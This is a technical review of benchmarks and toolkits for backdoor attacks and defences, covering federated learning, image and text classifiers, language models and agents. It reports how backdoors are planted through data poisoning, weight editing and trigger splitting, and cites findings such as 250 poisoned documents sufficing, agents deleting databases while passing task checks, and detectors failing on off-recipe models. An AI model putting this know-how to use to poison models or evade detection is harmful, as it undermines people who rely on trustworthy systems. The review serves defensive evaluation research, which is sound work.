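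In federated learning, attack success changes from round to round, so a single measurement is not enough. Dao and colleagues report the average over the last 30 rounds of the attack, the highest value in any round, and the backdoor's lifespan, which is the number of rounds after the attack for which success stays above 50%. The lifespan depends heavily on the 50% cut-off, so a backdoor that succeeds 49% of the time for all 300 rounds has a lifespan of zero.

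BackFed has 14 attacks and 17 defences. Seven attacks poison a client's data, and the other seven manipulate its training or update. Nine defences change how the server combines updates, six try to detect malicious updates, one modifies the combined model, and one works on the clients. Researchers add a server-side defence by writing a new kind of server, and an attack by writing a new kind of malicious client or trigger.

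Most repair methods from the image toolkits need clean images, so they cannot be used under Dao and colleagues' assumption that the server has none. A server that did have some could apply fine-pruning or ANP to the combined model in the usual way.

Simulating many clients one after another is slow, so BackFed trains several at once in separate processes. With 100 clients per round on CIFAR-10 and four graphics cards, it was more than seven times as fast as FLPoison, an earlier federated benchmark. The speedup grows with the number of clients, so BackFed's own CIFAR-10 experiments, which use only ten per round, probably gain less. Running clients in parallel also takes more memory.

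### Errors in the original attack code

Dao and colleagues also found mistakes in the code that researchers had published with their attacks. Most attacks added the trigger after normalising the image, which rescales its pixel values, although a real attacker has to change the image itself. The code for A3FL, an attack that keeps optimising its trigger during training, allowed pixel values from −2 to 2 where only 0 to 1 was possible. A3FL became significantly less successful once Dao and colleagues corrected this. The code for Neurotoxin, which tries to make backdoors last longer, trained and tested the backdoor on the same data.

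The code for the attack 3DFed also miscalculated a distance that the detector DeepSight relies on, which made malicious updates harder to detect. An attack could therefore appear to evade DeepSight when it had only evaded a faulty implementation. According to the 2026 conference version of *BackFed*, many attacks also need so much training time that a server could exclude them by setting a deadline.

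### Which defences survive random participation?

Many earlier tests used a one-off attack, in which malicious clients take part in a single round and send greatly enlarged updates. Under random participation, they send ordinary-sized updates whenever the server selects them. These are BackFed's results for a fixed 5 × 5 trigger on CIFAR-10:

| Server's method | Attack success, one-off | Attack success, random participation | Lifespan, random participation |
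|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg (no defence) | 99.4% | 58.2% | 263 rounds |
| Norm clipping | 0.0% | 48.9% | 127 rounds |
| Trimmed mean | 0.8% | 82.6% | 20 rounds |
| Median | 49.8% | 59.5% | 6 rounds |
| FoolsGold | 100.0% | 86.5% | 30 rounds |
| Krum | 75.8% | 5.1% | 0 rounds |

Norm clipping limits the size of each update. Trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values of each weight before averaging, and the median takes the middle value. FoolsGold gives less influence to clients whose updates resemble one another. Krum keeps only the update closest to the others.

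Of the five defences, trimmed mean ranks second against the one-off attack and fourth under random participation, while Krum rises from fourth to first and FoolsGold is last in both cases. Norm clipping and trimmed mean stop enlarged updates because these are obvious outliers, but do little against updates of ordinary size. Krum fails against the one-off attack because the enlarged malicious updates lie close to one another, so it picks one of them. However, the experiment changes both the timing of the attack and the size of the updates, so it does not show how much of the difference comes from participation alone.

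Several defences also did worse than no defence under random participation, perhaps partly because of the settings Dao and colleagues used. They set the server's learning rate to 0.1 for methods that use one. In their separate tests, a higher rate made a backdoor stronger during the attack and quicker to fade afterwards. Trimmed mean, median and FoolsGold show the same pattern compared with FedAvg. If these defences took full steps while FedAvg took steps a tenth as long, the comparison measures the effect of step length as well as that of the defence.

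The detectors raise different problems. Precision is the share of flagged updates that really are malicious, and recall is the share of malicious updates that the detector flags. Both columns below refer to the fixed trigger:

| Detector | Precision | Recall | Attack success, fixed trigger | Attack success, A3FL | Attack success, IBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | – | 58.2% | 96.9% | 100.0% |
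| FLAME | 4.1% | 11.5% | 84.2% | 99.6% | 100.0% |
| DeepSight | 6.7% | 10.4% | 68.2% | 96.9% | 100.0% |
| BackdoorIndicator | 10.7% | 66.6% | 81.6% | 17.2% | 100.0% |
| Multi-Krum | 83.0% | 83.0% | 12.2% | 60.5% | 100.0% |

In rounds with at least one attacker, about 15% of the selected clients are malicious on average, so flagging clients at random would give about 15% precision. FLAME and DeepSight did worse than this and mostly removed honest updates, which left the attackers with more influence.

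BackdoorIndicator catches two-thirds of the malicious updates, but a rough calculation from its precision and recall suggests that it flags about nine of the ten clients in such a round. By the same calculation, more than half of the few updates it accepts are malicious, which would explain why attack success is higher with this detector than without it.

Multi-Krum, a version of Krum that keeps several updates, looks best, but Dao and colleagues gave it the number of malicious updates in each round, which is why its precision equals its recall. The operator of a real server would have to estimate this number, and would lose honest updates if the estimate were too high or admit malicious ones if it were too low.

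IBA, which trains a network to generate triggers, succeeded every time against all these detectors. Yet Multi-Krum caught 81.8% of its malicious updates, so poor detection cannot fully explain this. Dao and colleagues observed success rates of up to 60% with optimised triggers before any poisoning, because the triggers fooled the clean model as adversarial examples do. Filtering updates cannot prevent that, so tests of these attacks need a control model trained the same way but without poisoning. Only success above the control's rate is evidence of a backdoor.

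The robust learning rate (RLR) defence reverses the server's update to a weight when too few clients agree on its direction. In the main CIFAR-10 experiments, it was the only defence to keep IBA's success rate below 100%, at 60.8%. But in a separate test without an attack, models trained with RLR reached only 27.9% clean accuracy, compared with 74.8% for FedAvg, 73.3% for norm clipping and 10.2% for FoolsGold. Dao and colleagues list these figures under FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters in 62 classes, although 10.2% looks more like guessing among CIFAR-10's ten classes.

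The RLR results also show that the average attack success over the last 30 rounds can mislead, because a server might release its model after a round in which the backdoor works. Against the fixed trigger on CIFAR-10, that average was 11.3%, but attack success had reached 100% in at least one round and the lifespan was 97 rounds.

### Splitting a trigger among clients

The distributed backdoor attack (DBA) divides a trigger into pieces and gives each malicious client one piece to train on. Its inventors reported that this worked better than a single attacker with the whole trigger. Dao and colleagues found the opposite when malicious clients took part at random. On CIFAR-10, DBA succeeded 37.8% of the time, compared with 58.2% for a whole trigger with the same number of pixels. On FEMNIST, the rates were 0.2% and 65.2%.

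Dao and colleagues attribute DBA's failure to timing, because the original experiments made all the attackers take part together. With 10 malicious clients among 100 and ten clients selected per round, a third of the rounds contain no attacker, and fewer than 1% contain four or more. When they made the attackers take part together again, DBA became stronger and lasted longer.

The original comparison also used four attackers for DBA and only one for its rival, so nobody could tell whether splitting the trigger or adding attackers made the difference. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Splitting the Trigger or Adding Attackers?*, separated the two effects in 875 training runs. Adding attackers who all used the whole trigger raised attack success by an average of 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points, depending on the setting. Splitting the trigger among the same number of attackers changed attack success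 by between −16.5 and +18.5 points when both versions had the same amount of tuning. The 65-point gap on FEMNIST in BackFed is far outside that range, so BackFed's particular settings probably contributed to it.

Whether splitting the trigger helped depended on where the pieces were placed. DBA's original layout, with the pieces close together, brought no gain. Placing the pieces in the four corners of the image worked better than using the whole trigger on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, and attack success was 23.0 points higher after a repair with Neural Cleanse.

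The pieces also worked separately. Lian and colleagues found no model that needed them all, although Dao and colleagues describe a distributed backdoor as one that activates only when all the necessary pieces are present. The best single piece typically achieved 86% of the full trigger's success, compared with 19% in models trained on the whole trigger. A toolkit should therefore test each piece as well as the complete pattern, or a defence could pass while several smaller triggers still worked.

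Persistence is harder to compare because 12 of the 19 studies that Lian and colleagues reviewed did not report what happened after the attackers stopped. BackFed runs 300 attack-free rounds to measure this for the attacks it includes.

### How realistic are the attackers?

BackFed's random participation is more realistic than forcing every attacker into every round, but its attackers still control a tenth of all clients. That is ten simulated devices in the CIFAR-10 experiment and more than 8,000 accounts in the Reddit experiment, where each of the 83,293 authors is a client. An attacker with only a few dozen accounts would rarely be selected, so a defence that fails in BackFed might still be good enough against them.

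The triggers may be unrealistic in the other direction. Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026), in *Beyond Corner Patches*, point out that most tests of federated backdoors use artificial patches that are unlikely to occur in practice. Their attack, SABLE, uses natural-looking changes that fit the content of the image. BackFed's fixed trigger is a patch, so its results for that attack provide little evidence of how defences handle such changes. BackFed's edge-case attack comes closer, because it uses rare but real images as triggers. Against Krum on FEMNIST, the fixed-trigger attack succeeded 0.2% of the time and the edge-case attack 96.5%.

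## What has to change for language models?

Text classifiers need only small changes. For example, an attacker might want a film-review classifier to label every review containing a certain word as negative. Attack success is then the share of positive reviews that the model labels negative once the word is added. BackdoorMBTI and BackFed include text alongside other data, but the first toolkit made for text was OpenBackdoor, which Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2022) introduced in *A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning*. It has 12 attacks and five defences.

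Cui and colleagues thought that earlier experiments had mixed up attackers with different powers. They divided attacks by what the attacker releases, and each release calls for a different test:

| The attacker releases | The attacker controls | What the test should include |
|---|---|---|
| A dataset | Training examples only | Several poisoning rates, with correct and incorrect labels |
| A general pre-trained model | The model and its training, but not the user's task | Several tasks, after the user has fine-tuned on clean data |
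| A model fine-tuned for one task | Data, model and training | Direct use, and further fine-tuning on clean data |

Whether an attack works can depend on the user's own training. Cui and colleagues fine-tuned a pre-trained model, backdoored with the NeuBA attack, for four tasks. The attack succeeded 73.4% of the time on film reviews and 79.8% on hate speech, but only 2.1% on news topics and 1.0% on spam. They attribute the low rates to the larger dataset for news and the longer texts for spam.

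They also found that fine-tuning on a large dataset erased most backdoors planted with a small one. For instance, the success rate of the RIPPLES attack fell from 100% to 16.8% when the user fine-tuned on IMDB, a large set of film reviews. But the IMDB reviews are about 12 times as long as the texts in the attacker's dataset, so a trigger word makes up much less of each test text. The experiment does not separate the effect of dataset size from that of text length.

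### Fluency and meaning

A faint change to an image can escape notice, but any change to a text is there to read. OpenBackdoor therefore scores the poisoned texts themselves. It counts grammar errors and measures perplexity, which is high when a language model finds a text surprising. It also uses a separate model to score how much of the original meaning survives, with 100 as the maximum. These are the results for four kinds of trigger on short film reviews:

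| Trigger | Change in perplexity | Change in grammar errors | Similarity of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | +413 | +0.74 | 93.0 |
| Fixed sentence | −142 | +0.04 | 83.8 |
| Unusual sentence structure | −167 | +0.71 | 66.5 |
| Writing style | +228 | −2.61 | 59.4 |

The rare word barely affects the meaning but makes the text look odd. ONION, a defence that deletes words that make a text less fluent, cut the rare-word attack's success rate from 100% to 20.5%, but the fixed-sentence attack still succeeded 95.5% of the time. Although the fixed sentence is fluent, someone who searched the training set for repeated sentences would find it at once.

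Rewriting a review may change its meaning so that it no longer praises the film. If the classifier then answers "negative", it may be right, but the answer still counts as a successful attack. Cui and colleagues measured attack success of around 20% on models trained without any poisoned data. When they removed every poisoned example from a training set before training, attacks still succeeded 12.3% of the time with the rare-word trigger and 32.5% with the sentence-structure trigger.

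Those figures are the best that a data filter can be expected to reach. CUBE, a defence that Cui and colleagues propose, groups training texts by their internal features and keeps the largest group for each label. It left attack success at 45.6% for the sentence structure, which looks much less like a failure when compared with 32.5% instead of zero. The attack TrojanLM still succeeded 92.7% of the time after fine-tuning on IMDB, but its poisoned texts scored 7.1 for similarity of meaning, so much of that success may have nothing to do with a backdoor.

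### What counts as success in free text?

A model that writes free text has no target class, so the experimenter needs a rule for recognising the output the attacker wants, such as a fixed phrase, a refusal, a harmful answer, a hostile tone or a wrong piece of reasoning. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, planted eight backdoors in the same models and checked the outputs with an exact-sentence search, a language-identification program, a test for capital letters and a sentiment classifier. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, recognised gibberish by its perplexity and used another language model to classify whether an answer complied with a harmful request.

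String matching takes little compute and is repeatable, but it misses paraphrases, and a search for "I'm sorry" wrongly counts an apology followed by a full answer as a refusal. A model used as a judge handles varied wording better, but its verdicts may change when its developer updates it.

The rule can change the result far more than most defences do. Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorLLM*, tested an attack that adds a false last step to a model's reasoning. On mathematics problems, the step multiplies the correct answer by a fixed number. Their results for GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, give three different success rates for the same responses:

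| What counts as success | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Any wrong answer | 98.1% | 99.1% |
| The false step appears | 82.5% | 99.2% |
| The answer is exactly the one the attacker wanted | 8.6% | 84.4% |

The first row is 100% minus the reported accuracy. Li, Huang and colleagues call the reported figure "clean accuracy", but it evidently comes from triggered prompts, because on yes-or-no questions that figure and the rate of attacker-chosen answers add up to almost exactly 100%.

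Llama-2-7B solves only 21.2% of these problems without an attack, so counting every wrong answer as a success overstates the attack's effect. Requiring the exact altered answer understates it, because the model has to solve the problem before it can multiply the solution. Li, Huang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are more vulnerable to this attack. The gap in success rate between the two models is 17 points if producing the false step counts as success and 76 points if the answer has to match.

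### BackdoorLLM

BackdoorLLM was the first broad benchmark for backdoors in models that write text. It covers eight attacks, seven goals, six main models and seven defences, with more than 200 experiments. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, published *BackdoorLLM* in its 2025 datasets and benchmarks track.

The attacks work in four ways: some poison the fine-tuning data, one edits the model's weights directly, one shifts its internal activity while it runs, and one plants false reasoning in the prompt. The prompt attack doesn't change the weights, so there is nothing for fine-tuning or pruning to repair. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) also lists pre-training and training on human feedback as stages where poisoning can occur.

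Data poisoning worked well on most models and goals. The results for harmful requests also show why a benchmark needs the success rate without the trigger. These are the shares of harmful requests that each model answered, before and after a simple data-poisoning attack:

| Model | Unpoisoned, with trigger | Backdoored, no trigger | Backdoored, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 26.3% | 35.4% | 87.9% |
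| Llama-2-13B | 15.8% | 9.1% | 90.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 31.7% | 36.7% | 86.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 83.2% | 57.9% | 89.8% |

The attack had much less effect on Mistral than on Llama-2-13B, although the four backdoors look equally serious in the last column. Mistral answered 83.2% of the requests before it was poisoned, so the attack added less than seven percentage points, compared with 75 for Llama-2-13B. When the trigger was absent, the poisoned Mistral answered fewer requests than the original, probably because the fine-tuning data also included harmful requests without the trigger, followed by refusals. The figures for the two unpoisoned Llama-2 models are less certain, because they equal 5/19 and 3/19 and so may come from only 19 requests.

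Planting a backdoor by editing weights worked much better on older, smaller models. On film reviews, it made GPT-2 give the attacker's answer 99.5% of the time, but Llama-3-8B only 60.7%. A model with no backdoor gives that answer about half the time, because there are only two classes. The models differ in age and training as well as size, so size may not be the cause.

Li, Huang and colleagues tested defences only against data poisoning. The table gives average attack success on Llama-2-7B for two goals, a fixed refusal to ordinary requests and a harmful answer to dangerous ones:

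| Defence | Fixed refusal | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 84.2% |
| Storing weights at lower precision | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 38.0% | 83.8% |
| Pruning | 27.2% | 85.7% |
| Changing the sampling temperature | 18.1% | 83.6% |
| CROW | 4.7% | 85.6% |
| CleanGen | 0.1% | 42.2% |

CROW trains the model so that small disturbances have less effect on its internal layers. CleanGen looks for and replaces suspicious words as the model generates text.

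CROW stopped nearly all the attacks that made models refuse requests but did nothing against those that made them give harmful answers, so testing only on refusals would overstate how well it works. Li, Huang and colleagues suggest that a fixed response is easier to suppress because the trigger always leads to the same words. CleanGen's 42.2% is better than it looks, since the poisoned models answered between 27% and 38% of harmful requests even without a trigger.

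The defence table gives 96.1% attack success for harmful answers with no defence, but that number repeats the result of the film-review test. This report instead uses 84.2%, from the main experiment. Measured from 84.2%, fine-tuning barely lowers attack success, although the 96.1% baseline makes it seem to remove 12 percentage points.

The temperature result also needs careful interpretation. Temperature sets how randomly a model picks its next word, and Li, Huang and colleagues used 3.0 for the refusal test because it worked best in their search. At that setting a model is likely to write nonsense, which would rarely contain the refusal. They checked the defended models' quality with perplexity, which was the same to two decimal places with and without this defence. But they presumably calculated it on existing text rather than the models' output, so it could not have revealed the damage.

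### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

| | BackdoorLLM | ELBA-Bench | BackdoorAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | August 2024 | February 2025 | January 2026 |
| Attacks | 8 | 12 | 7 |
| Tasks | 7 goals | 18 datasets | 4 agent applications |
| Models | 6, open | 12, open and closed | Open and closed |
| Experiments | Over 200 | Over 1,300 | Not given |

The two newer benchmarks focus on attacks. *ELBA-Bench* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compares attacks that fine-tune a small part of the model with attacks that only change the prompt, and finds that the fine-tuning attacks usually work better on classification.

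They also measure the false trigger rate, which is how often a similar but incorrect trigger activates the backdoor. On Llama-2-7B with a set of tweets, two attacks succeeded every time with the real trigger, but one had a false trigger rate of 10.5% and the other 99.0%. The second would be much easier to discover by accident, but attack success and clean accuracy would not show the difference.

Attacks with the same name can give very different results in the two benchmarks, even on the same model. On short film reviews with Llama-2-7B, BadNets succeeded 100% of the time in BackdoorLLM and 51.5% in ELBA-Bench. If ELBA-Bench includes reviews that already belong to the target class, as BackdoorLLM apparently does, then 51.5% means that BadNets did not work at all. For VPI, an attack whose trigger is a topic, success on harmful requests was 81.8% in one benchmark and 14.8% in the other.

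*BackdoorAgent* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends backdoor testing to agents, which plan, look things up in a memory and use tools over many steps. The attacker tampers with one of these stages, and the model itself can be a closed commercial one. In tests with a GPT model, the trigger persisted through the workflow in 43.6% of attacks on planning, 60.3% of those on tools and 78.0% of those on memory.

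Feng and colleagues count an attack as successful if the agent does what the attacker specified, and they check separately whether it completed the user's task. An agent can do both, such as by writing correct code and also deleting a database. In a web-browsing test with Claude Sonnet 4.5, one attack succeeded in 97.4% of runs, and the agent passed the task check in 98.4% of the same runs. High accuracy on triggered tasks therefore does not rule out a successful attack on an agent, although it would for an image classifier.

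The same attack had no success on the web test with GPT-4o mini, so results for one model are a poor guide to another. Many papers still use old models. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) mainly uses Llama-2-7B, from 2023, citing its wide use in earlier backdoor research. Using a common model makes comparison easier, but it carries the same risk as testing every image defence on CIFAR-10. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) uses newer models, Gemma 3 and Qwen3, and checks how a repair affects attack success, capability, safety and the general distribution of outputs.

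### Counting documents instead of percentages

Image benchmarks usually plot results against the poisoning rate, but doing the same for language models can reverse a conclusion. Souly and colleagues trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters from scratch, and hid a backdoor that made them write gibberish after a trigger. Each model was trained on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, so the largest had over 20 times as much training text as the smallest. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked on every model size with 250, even though those 250 made up a much smaller share of the largest model's training text.

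A poisoned document had 1,680 tokens on average, so 250 of them contain 420,000. For a model with $P$ parameters, the poisoning rate is therefore

$$\epsilon = \frac{250 \times 1680}{20P} = \frac{21{,}000}{P}.$$

The rate falls as the model grows, although the attacker's work stays the same:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Rate with 250 documents | Documents needed for a rate of 0.0035% |
|---|---|---|---|
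| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 833 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 2,917 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 5,417 |

If a benchmark fixed the poisoning rate at 0.00016% for every model, the largest would get 250 poisoned documents and acquire the backdoor, while the smallest would get about 12 and almost certainly stay clean. Large models would then appear more vulnerable, even though the same number of documents is enough for both. Earlier work assumed that attackers could control 0.1% of the training text, which for the largest model would mean about 155,000 documents of this length. One person with a website could publish 250, so the attack is more practical than that assumption suggests.

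In smaller experiments with other attack goals, the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the training data. Souly and colleagues continued training a 6.9-billion-parameter model to implant a backdoor that switched its output to German, and they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to answer harmful requests after a trigger.

However, the figure of 250 applies only to one simple behaviour and to models of up to 13 billion parameters. Packing many poisoned documents into the same training batch raised the number needed, perhaps because the model then gets fewer separate updates from them. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, at a speed that depended on how the poisoned documents had been distributed. The number of poisoned documents is a better basis for comparison than their share of the training data, but a benchmark still has to fix their length,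 their placement and the training that follows.

For its harmful-request test, BackdoorLLM fine-tuned models on 400 poisoned examples and 400 clean ones, a poisoning rate of 50%. That rate would be unreasonably high for an image dataset, but 400 poisoned examples is a modest number.

### Do detectors work outside their benchmarks?

Researchers have developed most detectors for language models on collections of backdoored classifiers, such as those from the TrojAI contest. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) suspected that these collections were too uniform, because their makers had trained nearly all the models with ordinary settings, while an attacker can choose others.

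Yan and colleagues first ran three detectors on 140 TrojAI models, half of which had a backdoor. The detectors correctly identified between 69% and 81% of the backdoored models and between 83% and 100% of the clean ones. The researchers then trained their own backdoored models with two datasets and three kinds of trigger, varying how intensively they trained each model on the poisoned examples. Training more or less intensively than usual made the backdoor harder to detect in 12 of the 18 combinations of dataset, trigger and detector. In one case, a detector's accuracy fell from 100% to zero.

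The reasons differ between methods. Two of the detectors search for a trigger by following small improvements, much as Neural Cleanse does. Intensive training leaves few such improvements to follow, while light training makes the real trigger look too weak to be suspicious. The third detector is trained to recognise the weights of backdoored models, and intensive training produces weights unlike those in its training data.

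One of the detectors also missed almost all the backdoored film-review models with ordinary training. Its good average on the TrojAI models had hidden this failure. A benchmark therefore needs to report results separately for each dataset and trigger, and to include victim models trained with several different recipes.

These experiments used one fairly small classifier, RoBERTa-base. Models that write text are probably harder for this kind of detector. The detector can try each of a classifier's classes as the possible target, but nobody can list every sentence or behaviour that an attacker might want.

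### Did the repair damage the model?

Removing a backdoor may also make a language model less capable. Comparing the repaired model with the original can give a misleading measure of this effect, as Bouger and colleagues' results show.

One study planted eight backdoors by continuing the pre-training of existing models on web text, with 1% of the examples poisoned for each backdoor (about 500 at the study's batch size). It then removed one backdoor at a time by training the model to continue normally after that backdoor's trigger. Removing one often suppressed others. On Llama-3.1-8B, for example, removing the backdoor that switched the output to German also disabled the one that switched it to French.

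Backdoors that produced a fixed sentence mostly survived the removal of other backdoors. In BackdoorLLM, however, the fixed refusal was the easier behaviour to remove. How hard a behaviour is to remove evidently depends on the method as well as the behaviour. All the triggers in Bouger and colleagues' main experiment were sequences of three rare words, so the models may partly have learned to ignore that pattern. When the researchers replaced one trigger with emojis, how removing one backdoor affected the other depended on which one they removed.

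They checked capability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The scores for Qwen3-8B were:

| Model | MMLU score |
|---|---|
| Original | 74.7 |
| After planting the backdoors | 70.0 |
| After further training on clean text only | 69.9 |
| After removing a backdoor | 69.5 to 69.8 |

The repair accounts for at most half a point of the drop of about five points between the first and last rows. Further training on clean text alone causes a drop of 0.1 points. Bouger and colleagues attribute the drop before the repair to continued pre-training on web text, not to the backdoors.

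Their evidence for the second part is indirect. The clean-text control starts from the backdoored model, so it cannot show what the first round of training would have done without poison. Results from Gaperon-8B support their explanation, because its score rose from 43.3 to 50.0 after similar training. A change of training text could plausibly help one model and harm another, whereas planting backdoors is unlikely to add nearly seven points. To settle the question for Qwen3-8B, they would need to train the original model on the same web text for the same number of steps, but without the triggers.

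## How should a new defence be tested with a toolkit?

Bouger and colleagues could have answered that question with one more training run. Controls like this take the least work when a researcher plans them before the first experiment. The amount of other testing a new defence needs depends partly on what its developer takes from a toolkit.

### What researchers take from a toolkit

Most researchers want baseline code so that they don't have to rewrite five or six competing defences, which is slow and can introduce errors. For *TARE*, their 2026 study of backdoor defences, Xu and colleagues wrote their own version of Neural Cleanse, and its search could not produce a pattern as bright as the white square it was meant to find. After they corrected this and the penalty on pattern size, the method flagged all 14 backdoored models instead of nine, and average attack success on the repaired models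 fell from 36.8% to 0.8%. A new defence would have looked much better in a comparison with the faulty version than with the corrected one.

A toolkit's code can also make comparisons unfair. BackdoorBench's version of ANP chooses how much to prune using attack success on the test set, which a real defender can't measure. When Xu and colleagues switched to a rule that ignores attack success, ANP's loss of clean accuracy on models without a working backdoor rose from 2.49 to 6.44 points. ANP as supplied therefore uses information that the new defence probably lacks.

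Thirteen of the 48 defence papers that Xu and colleagues read reuse BackdoorBench's ready-made victim models, along with any faults in them, such as a learning rate that never falls during training for three of the attacks. Results on these models may not carry over to others. BackdoorBench's fine-tuning reduced BadNets' average success rate to 1.5% on models trained with the toolkit's recipe, but 36.9% of attacks still succeeded on models that Xu and colleagues trained with their own recipe, which used a slightly different network and half the poisoning rate.

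Copying numbers from the leaderboard takes no computing, but each entry comes from a single run. When Xu and colleagues trained 11 models with the WaNet attack in BackdoorBench, only eight reached 90% attack success. Comparing a new defence with the copied numbers is also fair only if it has the same amount of clean data. In one of their experiments, fine-pruning lowered clean accuracy by 3.79 points with 1% of the clean data and by 0.28 points with all of it.

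Some researchers build new methods on a toolkit's code. TrojanZoo's repository, for instance, contains the code for two other papers by its developers. This makes a method easier to compare with others, provided its developers specify the settings. The released code for TSBD, a 2024 repair method that resets part of the network, tries 11 values for how much to reset without selecting one. Xu and colleagues ran it inside BackdoorBench on models backdoored with WaNet. Clean accuracy rose by 2.90 points with the value printed in the TSBD paper but fell by 18.30 points with the last value in the code's list.

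### Upkeep and changes between versions

Code that nobody maintains gradually stops working. According to Ecosyste.ms, OpenBackdoor's code last changed on 10 April 2023, and 17 issues were open two years later. The site's *GitHub / thunlp / openbackdoor issue stats*, from around the end of 2024, shows 12 new issues over the previous year but no proposed changes to the code. Ecosyste.ms also shows that BackdoorMBTI had gone about five months without a change by spring 2025.

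Newer projects tend to be more active. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / thinh-dao / BackFed* shows that in about August 2025, when the repository was three months old, it had one open issue and had been changed within the previous few days. BackdoorLLM's release notes run from August 2024 to September 2025, according to SourcePulse's *BackdoorLLM by bboylyg*.

Old libraries are a problem even when the toolkit's own code is sound. Li and colleagues specify PyTorch 1.8.0, from 2021, and Python 3.8, which has received no security fixes since October 2024. These versions may not work with recent graphics cards, and newer versions may change the results.

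Documentation can fall behind the code too. BackdoorBench's website guide still lists eight attacks and nine defences and gives `badnet_attack.py` as the script for running BadNets, whereas the README uses `badnet.py`. Xu and colleagues found that three defences (EP, BNP and NAB) did not run in their copy of the July 2025 code. These failures waste time, but the user notices them.

A correction that changes the results without causing an error is more dangerous. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026), a study of how visible different backdoors are, adopts one such fix from BackdoorBench. Some attacks, including WaNet, poison a share of each training batch. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, a batch of 128 images should contain 0.128 poisoned images on average. Rounding down poisons nothing, while rounding up to one image raises the rate to 0.78%, nearly eight times too high. The fix achieves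 the right overall rate by putting one poisoned image into about 13% of the batches. Two papers could report the same attack at the same rate but have trained very different victim models because one used the code from before the fix.

Xu and colleagues found a more serious error in their own code, which used the same random numbers to choose the attacker's images and the defender's clean ones. The defender was therefore fine-tuning on exactly the images that the attacker had poisoned, now with correct labels and no trigger. After the team separated the two choices, successful repairs in their main CIFAR-10 experiment fell from 47 of 48 to 37 of 48.

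A paper should therefore name the toolkit and identify the exact version of its code by its commit, the label that a repository gives to each saved change. Xu and colleagues, for example, cite BackdoorBench commit f02e353. A release number is not always available, as BackdoorBox has no numbered releases. The researcher should also record the library versions and keep the final configuration files and the victim models.

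### Publishing attack code and backdoored models

The first of 11 recommendations in Abad and colleagues' survey is that every paper on a backdoor attack or defence should publish its code. About 80% of the 183 papers they surveyed did so. SRIBD, an institute in Shenzhen, released BackdoorBench to make methods easy to implement and to help future research. BackdoorLLM's developers released their toolkit in the hope of raising awareness of backdoors and advancing AI safety.

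Some researchers limit or delay what they release. Xu and colleagues do not distribute poisoned weights, although all the attacks they used were already public, and they provide their code and data on request. Abad and colleagues planned to share their code after a publisher had accepted the paper.

There is a strong case for releasing both code and models for small image classifiers. A competent programmer can implement BadNets in an afternoon, and few people would put a CIFAR-10 classifier into a product. Other researchers gain a lot from having the exact backdoored models.

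A backdoored language model is riskier to release because it is also a working chatbot, which someone could rename and upload elsewhere. BackdoorLLM's data and weights are for research only, according to SourcePulse, but such terms won't stop a malicious user. Publishing the training code and sharing the weights only with identified researchers would keep most of the scientific benefit. This would prevent casual misuse, although a capable attacker could still rebuild the model.

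### Choosing attacks and datasets

Suppose a researcher has invented a repair method that takes a finished image classifier and 2,500 clean images. Two of Abad and colleagues' recommendations hardly affect how to test it. The first is that the field should pay more attention to defences that act before or during training. This is reasonable, but people who download a finished model can't use such defences, as Abad and colleagues acknowledge. The second is to combine general defences with specialised ones, which concerns design more than testing.

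They also recommend choosing attacks, datasets and networks for their variety instead of their number. Five attacks could cover the main types:

| Attack | Reason to include it |
|---|---|
| BadNets | A simple visible patch, which any repair method should handle |
| Blended | A pattern over the whole image, which often survives fine-tuning |
| WaNet | Hard to see in the image but easy to find in the network's features |
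| AdaptivePatch | Designed to be hard to find in the features |
| SIG | A clean-label attack |

AdaptivePatch is in BackdoorBox and the other four are in BackdoorBench, so the researcher has to transfer the poisoned images from one toolkit to the other. Grond would be a harder test, because Abad and colleagues describe it as stealthy in the image, the features and the weights. Neither toolkit's README lists it, so the researcher would have to add it. Testing ten attacks that all use visible patches would take more computing and show less about the defence.

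The researcher must check that each attack works before applying any defence. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* uses a poisoning rate of 2% for WaNet on CIFAR-10, instead of the 0.3% used for most other attacks, because its faint trigger is hard for networks to learn at low rates. Xu and colleagues count a victim model only if the attack success rate is at least 90%. This rule is sensible, but the paper should also report how many victim models failed it, because otherwise a weak attack will look reliable.

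A good test also needs a large dataset. ImageNet-1K is the obvious choice, but its classes are too small for a clean-label attack such as SIG, so the researcher can run SIG on CIFAR-10 and use BadNets and Blended on ImageNet-1K. Memory may also be a problem, since some of Abad and colleagues' ImageNet runs failed after using more than 300 GB.

### Equal tuning and a control without an attack

Abad and colleagues say that a new defence should run with its default settings if its competitors do. If the researcher tunes the settings, every defence should get the same effort. Default settings tend to favour a new method, though, because its inventor probably chose them while watching results on BadNets and Blended, whereas the competitors' defaults come from other experiments. Tuning every defence equally is fairer but takes more work.

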